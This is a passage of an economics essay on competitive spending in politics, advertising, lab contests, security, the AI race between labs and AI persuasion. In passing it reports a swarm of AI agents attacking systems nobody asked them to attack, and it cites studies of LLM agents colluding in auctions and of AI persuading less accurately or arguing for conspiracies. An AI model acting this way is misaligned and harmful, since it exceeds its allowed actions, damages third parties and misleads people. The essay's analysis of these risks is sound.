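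Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that, without its donations, the sugar industry would have lost a 1985 vote in the House of Representatives by 203 to 210. It won by 267 to 146. The industry had given $192,000 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, a return of about $26,000 on every dollar.

If such returns were common, companies would rush to donate. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies didn't even have a political action committee, which collects donations on behalf of a company or union and passes them on to campaigns. Legal limits weren't holding donors back, since only 4% of these committees' donations to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 maximum.

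One explanation is that political donations buy very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on donations and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. They also scored members of the House from 0 to 100 on how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from companies changed a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. When they compared the same members over time, the effect of donations disappeared.

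This is fairly strong evidence that decisiveness is low, at least for recorded votes. But those votes are among the most public things a politician does, and a favour hidden in the wording of a bill wouldn't show up in them.

Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest instead that people donate because they enjoy taking part. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion in 2000, and the average donor gave about $115, too little to expect a favour in return. If donors were investing in government policy, campaign spending should grow with government budgets. In state governors' elections from 1976 to 2000, spending grew with personal income instead, and the size of the state's budget made no separate difference.

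The loss would also be smaller if donors enjoyed giving. A donor who gives $115 and gets $115 worth of enjoyment from it has lost nothing, even if the candidate spends the money on an advertisement that only cancels out the opponent's.

Interest groups may also prefer to spend their money on lobbying. They spent $3 billion on it in 1997 and 1998, ten times what their committees gave to campaigns. Adding this to the cost of the 2000 elections doubles the total, but that is still only 0.3% of a year's federal budget.

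Free-riding probably saves some money as well. A subsidy helps every company in an industry, including those that spent nothing to win it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Rivals that struggle to cooperate with their allies spend less against their opponents. Better coordination could therefore increase waste if it helped each side organise without helping the two sides reach a deal.

The contest formula is better at predicting which races attract money. It predicts that evenly matched rivals will spend more than rivals who already know who will win. In the 1990s, House races decided by less than 5 percentage points cost $1.35 million on average, against $396,000 for those decided by more than 30. The difference is in the predicted direction, though some of the money may itself have made races close.

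Changes in election rules may have reduced campaign spending in the past. As a share of national income, presidential campaigns in the 1880s and 1890s cost three times as much as typical campaigns since. Spending collapsed in the first decade of the 20th century, after states had introduced the secret ballot. Candidates had less reason to buy votes once they couldn't see how people voted. Reforms to the civil service and to campaign finance came in around the same time, so the secret ballot may not explain the whole decline.

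Campaign spending has risen sharply since 2000, but so has US output. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports figures from the tracking firm AdImpact showing that advertisers spent more than $12 billion on the 2026 midterms, the first time a midterm cycle had exceeded a presidential one. That was about 0.04% of annual US output, which SIPRI's numbers imply is about $31 trillion. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated the same percentage for all campaign spending in 2000. The 2026 figure counts only advertising, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign of runaway escalation.

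Corporate money is growing faster. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* puts federal corporate political spending on the midterms at $646 million, 40% more than in the 2024 presidential election. Corporations have spent $1.7 billion since 2010, when the Supreme Court lifted limits on what they could spend independently of candidates. That is still very little for 16 years of nearly unrestricted competition over the policies of the world's largest economy. AI companies are also new to political spending. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent only about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

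### When cigarette makers had to stop

If rivals' advertisements mostly cancel each other out, a ban that applies to all the rivals should save them money without driving away their customers. The United States came close to testing this when it banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971.

Cigarette sales rose after the 1971 advertising ban, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. That alone proves little, because anti-smoking advertisements went off the air at the same time. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) provides better evidence. It estimated supply and demand before and after the ban, and found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand in either period but did stimulate competition between the companies before the ban. So the companies seem to have used the advertisements to compete for existing smokers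 who might switch brands.

It is harder to tell whether the cigarette companies ended up richer. A 1979 Cato Institute article treated the ban as an example of an industry using regulation for its own ends, which would make sense if the ban had freed the companies from an expensive stalemate. Weaker competition should also have helped their profits. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stick with their brand, which protects an established company, but that demand also became more sensitive to price, which makes it harder to charge more. Neither publication measured profits.

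The tobacco companies moved the money from broadcast advertising to print, and later from advertising to promotions, rather than simply keeping it. Advertisements fell from 82% of tobacco marketing spending in 1970 to 21% in 1990. Banning one form of competition saves less than it seems to when rivals can switch to another. The burned fraction falls only if the substitutes are less effective or harder to expand.

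Even if the ban saved the companies money, the public might not have gained. An agreement among rivals can also protect them from newcomers by leaving fewer ways to tell customers about a new brand.

### People overspend in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers know the exact prize and the decisiveness of the contest. A typical experiment gives each player money to spend on lottery tickets for a cash prize, and players keep whatever they don't spend. A player who buys 60% of the tickets has a 60% chance of winning, which is the contest formula with r = 1.

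People in contest experiments spend much more than the formula predicts. Sheremeta's 2013 survey, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that the median experiment had overspending of 72%. If two players who should each spend 25% of the prize overspend by that much, each spends 43%, for a total of 86%. With three players, the total is about 115% of the prize, so on average they would do better by not competing.

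In Wei Dai's galaxy model, the same overspending would increase the amount the two players burn together from 0.5 to 0.86 of a galaxy, or from 25% to 43% of the total of two galaxies.

Sheremeta suggests that people may overspend because they make mistakes, misjudge probabilities, care how they do compared with others, or enjoy winning for its own sake. The payoffs may also matter, because overspending only slightly reduces a player's own profit. If one of two players spends 43% of the prize while the other spends the predicted 25%, the first player's expected profit drops from 25% of the prize to about 20%, which is easy to miss over a few rounds. If both spend 43%, each can expect only 7%. Most of that loss comes from the other player's overspending, so players learn only slowly from their own results to spend less.

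In their comment *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reexamined data from 30 experiments. Earlier analyses of these data had found that overspending increased with the number of rivals. It was highest when players had moderate budgets relative to the prize, and lower when they had very little or a great deal. Players with very little can't overspend by much, but it is less clear why those with a great deal would overspend less.

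Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that people generally respond to changes as the theory predicts. For example, they try harder for larger prizes, and a weaker player facing a much stronger one tends to give up. So the formula is a decent guide to what makes waste rise or fall, even where it gets the amount wrong.

Adding 72% to forecasts for governments or companies would be a mistake, because many of the players in these experiments meet for only an hour with small sums at stake. Repeated dealings can also make rivals more cooperative, as they did in the experiment by Durham and colleagues. But some of Sheremeta's reasons, such as the pleasure of winning, could easily apply to presidents.

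### AI agents as contestants

AI agents might avoid the mistakes people make in these contests, or might copy them. Researchers have mostly tested AI agents in related games, so the results are only weak evidence of how many resources the agents would burn in these contests.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that AI bidders offered more in such auctions than standard theory predicts for bidders who don't mind risk. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026), ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid for a prize worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only an estimate of its value. The winner of such an auction is often the bidder who overestimates the most. The agents partly allowed for this but still overpaid when their estimates were high. Showing them the results of past auctions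 reduced their losses.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports auctions, run in March 2024, in which pairs of AI agents bid against each other for 300 rounds. With one version of the prompt, the agents kept their bids down and each earned an average of 11.5% of the prize's value, while with another they bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%. These models are long out of date, but the experiment suggests that the priorities people give an agent may affect waste as much as how clever the agent is.

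High bids in these auctions only transferred money from the winner to the seller, and the losers paid nothing. In a contest over security or influence, every rival spends resources, even if it loses, and nobody receives what the rivals spend.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, tested AI in a game closer to a real contest. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. More than 200 people and several popular AI models submitted strategies in October and November 2025. People took the top ten places in both tournaments that included AI. The best strategy assigned 21 trips to each of two states, 17 to another, 13 to each of two more, and few to the remaining four. AI strategies tended to be simpler and more predictable.

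Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about how well today's AI would play. It is no evidence about how much AI would burn, because unused trips are worth nothing and both candidates may as well use all 100. Testing an agent's restraint would require a game that let it keep what it didn't spend, as the lottery experiments do for people.

### Decisiveness, budgets and rules

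Put side by side, the measured cases range from almost no waste to almost complete waste.

| Rivalry | What is at stake | Spending | Part of the stake spent | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar producers, 1985 | Over $5 billion in subsidies | $192,000 | 0.004% | Estimated effect of donations on one vote |
| US defence contractors, 2000 | $134 billion in contracts | $13.2 million | 0.01% | Donation records |
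| US campaigns, 1999–2000 | $2 trillion federal budget | $3 billion | 0.15% | Campaign finance records |
| World's armies, 2025 | At most, all output | $2,887 billion | 2.5% | National budgets |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2025 | At most, both countries' output | $274 billion | 10% | National budgets, excluding foreign aid to Ukraine |
| Two laboratory players | A cash prize | 43% of the prize each | 86% | Median overspending, applied to the formula with r = 1 |
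| Cigarette makers, before 1971 | Smokers who might switch brands | Unknown | Unknown | Demand before and after the ban |

The political and peacetime military figures are far below what the formula gives for r = 1. That could be because extra spending achieves little or because most of the prize isn't really available, and we can't tell which from spending totals alone. Fitting the 2000 campaigns with two equal sides and the whole federal budget as the prize requires an r of 0.003, but most of that budget goes to programmes that no donor could have redirected. The studies of votes in Congress test the effect of money directly, and they suggest low decisiveness. There is no such test for armies, but the jump in Ukraine's spending makes a small contested prize the more likely explanation for low peacetime spending.

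Budgets explain little of the gap, because real rivals usually stop spending well before they run out of money. Large American companies could easily have given a hundred times as much to politicians. Ukraine's share of output devoted to its military rose more than tenfold between 2016 and 2025, so most countries could evidently spend far more than they do in peacetime.

Rules seem to work best when they make the spending useless. The secret ballot made bribing voters a bad investment, and campaign spending fell. After the cigarette advertising ban, companies still competed for the same customers and had other ways to reach them, so they changed their methods. Limits on donations barely mattered because few donors wanted to give the maximum.

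Two rival countries keep their military spending low in peacetime mostly because neither is trying to take everything. That can change quickly, and they have no safeguard like the secret ballot to protect them from each other. Ukraine's military spending was 3.7% of GDP in 2016 and about ten times that share in 2025.

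## Arms and security spending under advanced AI

Advanced AI gives both attackers and defenders more for their money, so it could raise or lower the fraction of resources that rivals burn. Much depends on the offence-defence balance, or how much defence costs relative to attack.

Suppose two rivals have 100 units each, and each keeps an attack force worth 8 units.

| Defence needed to stop 1 unit of attack | Each spends on attack | Each spends on defence | Each has left | Burned fraction |
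|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 91.2 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 84 | 16% |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 12 | 88% |

The rivals burn ten times as many resources when defence is expensive as when it is cheap, even though the attack forces stay the same size.

Real rivals would also change their attack forces. If one side can cancel 8 units of attack by spending 0.8 on defence, the other has little reason to build them, and if neither side does, the two burn almost no resources. If defence costs ten times as much as attack, an equal rival does not have the resources to stop an attack force of just over 9 units. That rival would have to threaten retaliation, strike first or give in, and might then spend very little on defence.

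Making attack easier doesn't always increase the loss. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes a lot of arms and any war is large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. That last result wouldn't hold for every weapon. An engineered pathogen might be easy to use and hard to stop, but a war fought with one is unlikely to be small.

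### When both sides invest more

The table is based on the assumption that the cost of defence stays in proportion to the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that it may not. A wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it, so a country that pays for the other half gets far more than twice the protection.

They argue that in many conflicts, attackers benefit as both sides start to invest, and defenders benefit once both have invested enough. Their model of hacking starts with a system that has N hidden weaknesses. The attacker finds A of them at random, while the defender finds D and repairs them. The attacker can use only what the defender missed, so on average it has

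A × (N − D) / N

usable weaknesses. Suppose there are ten. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 that still work. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker is back to 0.9, and a defender who finds all ten leaves it with nothing.

Their model of a land invasion works similarly. Suppose a front has ten places to attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and attackers need to outnumber defenders two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one place, meets 0.1 units and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at each place and nothing gets through.

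In both models, a defender can use only a limited amount of protection. If finding and repairing each of ten weaknesses costs one unit, fixing them all costs ten units, however rich the attacker is. That is 10% of a budget of 100 units but 0.1% of a budget of 10,000. Greenblatt's hope that protection will become a trivial expense is most plausible where such a limit exists.

Missile defence probably has no such limit. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, on average one missile in ten gets through, or 100 in 1,000. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a defender who can tolerate only one hit needs three interceptors for each of the 1,000 missiles. So if both sides build a hundred times as many missiles, the defender needs 300 times as many interceptors. In theory a defender could fill the sky with interceptors,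 but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might be able to fill the sky effectively, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but the two are far from certain.

AI lets both sides do more of what they already do. It can search software for weaknesses and control more drones than people could. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searching to help attackers at first and defenders later. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, which helps the defender from the start. Defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

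Events in 2026 suggest that attackers and defenders are both quickly becoming more capable. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up over years, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many with its own models, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. A hospital with a small technical staff may take much longer than Anthropic to install a repair.

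Some writers think fears about the balance between attack and defence are exaggerated. The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares them to predictions that the world would run out of oil. When oil becomes scarce, its price rises, so people find more and use less. Similarly, when attacks become easier, people should defend themselves better. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers will overrun everyone, but it doesn't show that less will be wasted, because the extra defence is itself competitive spending.

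The same problem affects attempts to infer the offence-defence balance from history. Deaths in war show no clear long-run trend, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. A country can keep its deaths low by spending heavily on defence, and that spending wouldn't show up in a graph of deaths.

### A discovery that makes everyone spend

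Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

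Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Such a move gives users no new service and will leave their messages about as private as they already assumed.

Much of this spending would have happened anyway. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that organisations have been working on the move to post-quantum security for years because of the threat from quantum computers. The added loss is therefore the cost of hurrying, which could still be large for a military command system whose owners expected to keep the equipment for decades. In June, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that spending on post-quantum security would compete directly with investment in AI, according to Hale (2026), in *This credit rating giant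 feared by all countries*.

Secrecy may increase security spending. The companies are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are weak. The security engineer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advice as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of algorithms, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst thinks the wording could just repeat older guidance. An operator who can't tell who is right may have to replace more than necessary. A week of conflicting warnings also rattled financial markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

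If the new standards hold, this is a one-time loss of the kind Greenblatt expects, but they might not. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. No production system was affected, but the attack makes it more likely that organisations will have to change algorithms repeatedly. Hurst wants them to build systems that can switch algorithms without an outage, which costs more at first but makes every later change cheaper.

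The companies could have avoided forcing this expense by not looking for weaknesses. They argue that finding them early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument, since a third probably could too. If so, not looking would only have delayed the spending, perhaps until after an attack.

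### Paying with safety

Rivals can also burn value without spending extra money. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to build a powerful technology that might cause a disaster for all of them. A state that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely. In the accounting identity, this loss appears as a lower probability that the total survives.

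A simplified version with two equally capable AI labs shows how decisiveness affects this probability. Each lab chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A lab gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise. Lab 1's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(m(s₁ − s₂)))

where m measures decisiveness. Unlike r in the earlier contests, m applies to the difference between the rivals and not to their ratio.

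When the labs are level, each has an even chance of winning, so a small increase in a lab's safety is worth half that increase to it. But the same increase lowers its chance of winning by m/4 times as much, and a win is worth s. The lab stops adding safety when the gain equals the loss:

1/2 = s × m/4

so each lab chooses s = 2/m, or full safety if m is 2 or less. At m = 4, the chance of avoiding disaster is 50%. At m = 10, it is 20%. Each lab still has an even chance of winning, but a prize that was certain to survive now has an 80% chance of being destroyed.

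Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close.

Both effects appear in the two-lab example. Suppose m = 10 and everyone knows that one lab has a lead equal to half the performance it would give up for full safety. The leader then chooses a safety level of about 0.49 and the other lab about 0.13. Since the leader wins about 80% of the time, the chance of avoiding disaster is 41%, twice the chance when the labs are level.

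An earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals are more dangerous when they know more about each other. But in that model the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the result depends on high decisiveness. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer, because most rivals learn that they aren't close and have less to gain by cutting corners.

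A leader could also compensate a rival for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The agreement can be self-enforcing if both sides would lose enough by breaking it, though the usual problems of hidden information and shifting power still apply.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. According to Parekh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If followers can keep catching up, a small lead evidently doesn't win everything. But a lead could become much more decisive if a lab's AI starts improving its own successors faster than rivals can follow. The labs would then be in the most dangerous position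 in the model, close together in a race where small differences matter.

### What AI investment buys

Investors expect a great deal from this race. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings in September. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had by then made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic has since listed at $83 a share, and its shares traded at about $99 on 30 November. One per cent of a $30 trillion market would be $300 billion, so a company could justify enormous spending to gain a slightly larger share of it.

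Some of this spending looks like duplication. If the leading labs are only months apart, several are paying to develop similar models, and if one lab disappeared, customers would have something nearly as good a few months later. A lab that stopped spending would fall behind, but if all the labs cut back together, they could keep roughly the same positions. Part of the investment therefore meets the rough test for competitive spending.

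Unlike a tank brigade, an AI model is useful to people outside the rivalry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has an interest in saying so, but even a small part of that benefit would justify a lot of duplicated computing. Competition can also bring better models sooner.

Suppose one lab spends 50 units to develop a model worth 200 units to its users, a net gain of 150. If a rival also spends 50 and competition raises the value of the best model to 230, the net gain falls to 130 because total spending is now 100. The rival's 50 units have added 30 units of value and burned 20. If competition had raised the value to 260, the net gain would have been 160, and the rival's spending would have been worthwhile.

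Risk can change this conclusion. If the race creates a 10% chance of a disaster that makes the models worthless, their expected value falls from 260 to 234, and the net gain after 100 units of spending is 134. That is less than the 150 a single lab would have produced, even though most of the duplicated spending was productive. The race would compare even less favorably if the disaster also destroyed anything besides the models.

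Profits and losses are poor evidence of which case is closer to the truth. A lab can make a profit by taking customers from a rival with an equally good model, or lose money on a model that is worth far more to its users than they pay for it. Measuring the waste would require estimating how much later the technology would have arrived, and how much worse it would have been, with less competition.

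### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies argued in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. As The AI Daily Brief explained, they asked only for Washington to back international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. David Krueger told Fortune (2026) that it would be insane to hand such research over entirely to AI that wasn't clearly aligned.

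Amodei supported a slowdown in September, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Within a day, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would include:

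- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training as well as release
- independent evaluators who work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve future ones
- capability thresholds that a model may pass only if its safety and security have improved to match

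Anthropic has started with a wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

The difference between 14 days and 90 makes sense for a company worried about its share. Suppose a lab is 90 days ahead of a rival that never waits, and every wait delays it by the full time. With 14-day waits, it would still be ahead after six models, but a single 90-day wait would erase its lead. The actual delay should be smaller because researchers can keep working with older models, but a lab can accept a long wait much more easily if its rivals have to wait too.

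Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait per AI generation is absurdly short. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, the waits will have given humanity 84 extra days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

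The two-lab model may explain why they disagree. If there are only two labs and one drops out, the other is sure to win and can choose full safety, so stopping unilaterally would help. But if other labs are close behind, they keep racing, and the exit of a relatively careful lab may leave less careful ones in front. Häggström's proposal is therefore stronger if the company that stops can persuade others to follow, or if few rivals can take its place.

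*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the speed, and that the practices are still inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could also set an example from second place.

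Other critics suspect self-interest. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since restrictions on cigarette advertising may also have protected established companies. There is less reason for it when rules exempt newcomers until they approach the frontier. A law can reduce a shared risk even if the company that proposes it expects to benefit.

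The evaluators could help labs check that their rivals are keeping to an agreement, and proof that they are should make restraint easier. But the race models give the evaluators a reason to be careful about what they publish, because news that a rival is only days behind could encourage a lab to cut corners if the race is very decisive.

A waiting period also limits only one kind of competition. While a lab waits, it can still buy chips, recruit its rivals' researchers and prepare a larger training run, much as tobacco companies moved their advertising money to print and promotions. Amodei's proposals could therefore make a disaster less likely without reducing how much the labs spend against one another.

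## Persuasion and hedging under advanced AI

A rival that can't beat a group's aligned AI may do better by changing what the group wants. Christiano raises two separate worries about this in his list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

Christiano worries that people are a weak point in any AI that takes its goals from them. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival who persuades Paul to want something else redirects the AI without tampering with it. He also worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win converts more easily than the complicated mixture of things most people care about. Its supporters could then gain influence by argument, and people with subtler values couldn't do the same. Christiano thinks this difference in appeal matters more than manipulation, because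 it is a problem even before anyone has powerful AI.

Persuasion leaves shares stable only if the contest is symmetric. It isn't symmetric if one rival has more appeal than the other, even if they have identical AI. With manipulation, the contest stays symmetric between two human groups whose members are equally easy to fool. Each group can manipulate the other's members and protect its own, so their shares stay the same while both use up resources. But manipulation gives an advantage to an AI with fixed goals, such as a paperclip maximizer, because it has no members for a rival to manipulate.

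The contest formula gives a rough idea of what uneven appeal does. Suppose two groups compete for an audience worth 1, with r = 1, and a pound spent on group A's message persuades as well as a pounds spent on group B's. If A spends x and B spends y, A wins ax / (ax + y) of the audience. Setting each side's gain from a little more spending equal to its cost gives

x = y = a / (1 + a)²

| A's advantage (a) | Each spends | Burned in total | A wins | B wins | A's net gain | B's net gain |
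|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 67% | 33% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

As the contest becomes more uneven, the groups spend less and their shares move further apart. With a fourfold disadvantage, B spends 0.16 to win an audience worth 0.20, so it barely gains from competing.

### How persuasive AI is

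In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and personalization had smaller effects. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A rival can copy a prompt in an afternoon and a training method with more work, so an advantage from either probably wouldn't last long.

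AI is already more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still moved participants 4.1 points further than they did.

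The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

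Adding more claims seems to bring diminishing returns. Tripling the number of claims added about 4 points, and the data fit a logarithmic curve, so another tripling, to 110 claims, might add 4 more if people were willing to read that many.

The effects also fade. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A group that wants to keep its converts therefore has to keep talking to them, and this repeated spending can add up to a large loss.

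*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI talked to British adults about real petitions. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, this raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, with 14,779 participants in total. The approaches that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already supported the cause.

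If AI mainly mobilizes existing supporters, two equal campaigns could each bring out more of them and leave the balance between the sides about the same. The spending would then be almost purely competitive, unless people value taking part for its own sake.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates getting a voter to engage with a message from getting the voter to accept it. In the petition study, eight different strategies had similar effects on signing, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

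### When both sides have an AI

A real rival would argue back. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

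This suggests that opposing messages can cancel out, but the contest was uneven because the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them. No real rival could count on that advantage.

Other experiments let both sides argue at once. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of the same model defend opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology. Their experiments used 507 human judges in total. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. When only one AI argued, for an answer the researchers had assigned it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two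 opposing AIs and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

So the two sides' efforts don't simply cancel out. The judges would have been wrong more often if both debaters had stayed silent, which means at least some of the effort was worthwhile by the rough test for competitive spending. But each debater in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had only three turns of about 100 words. If debates ten times as long led to the same verdicts, the added nine tenths of the effort would be wasted. To measure that waste, researchers would have to increase both sides' effort together.

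The benefit may also disappear if people leave the judging to AI. When weaker models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage in persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Later, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory. After an AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. None of the four models tested raised that proportion by more than 8.8 points when arguing for the theory.

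This is reassuring about facts, but Christiano was worried about values, and nobody can fact-check a value claim such as "the universe should be as complex as possible."

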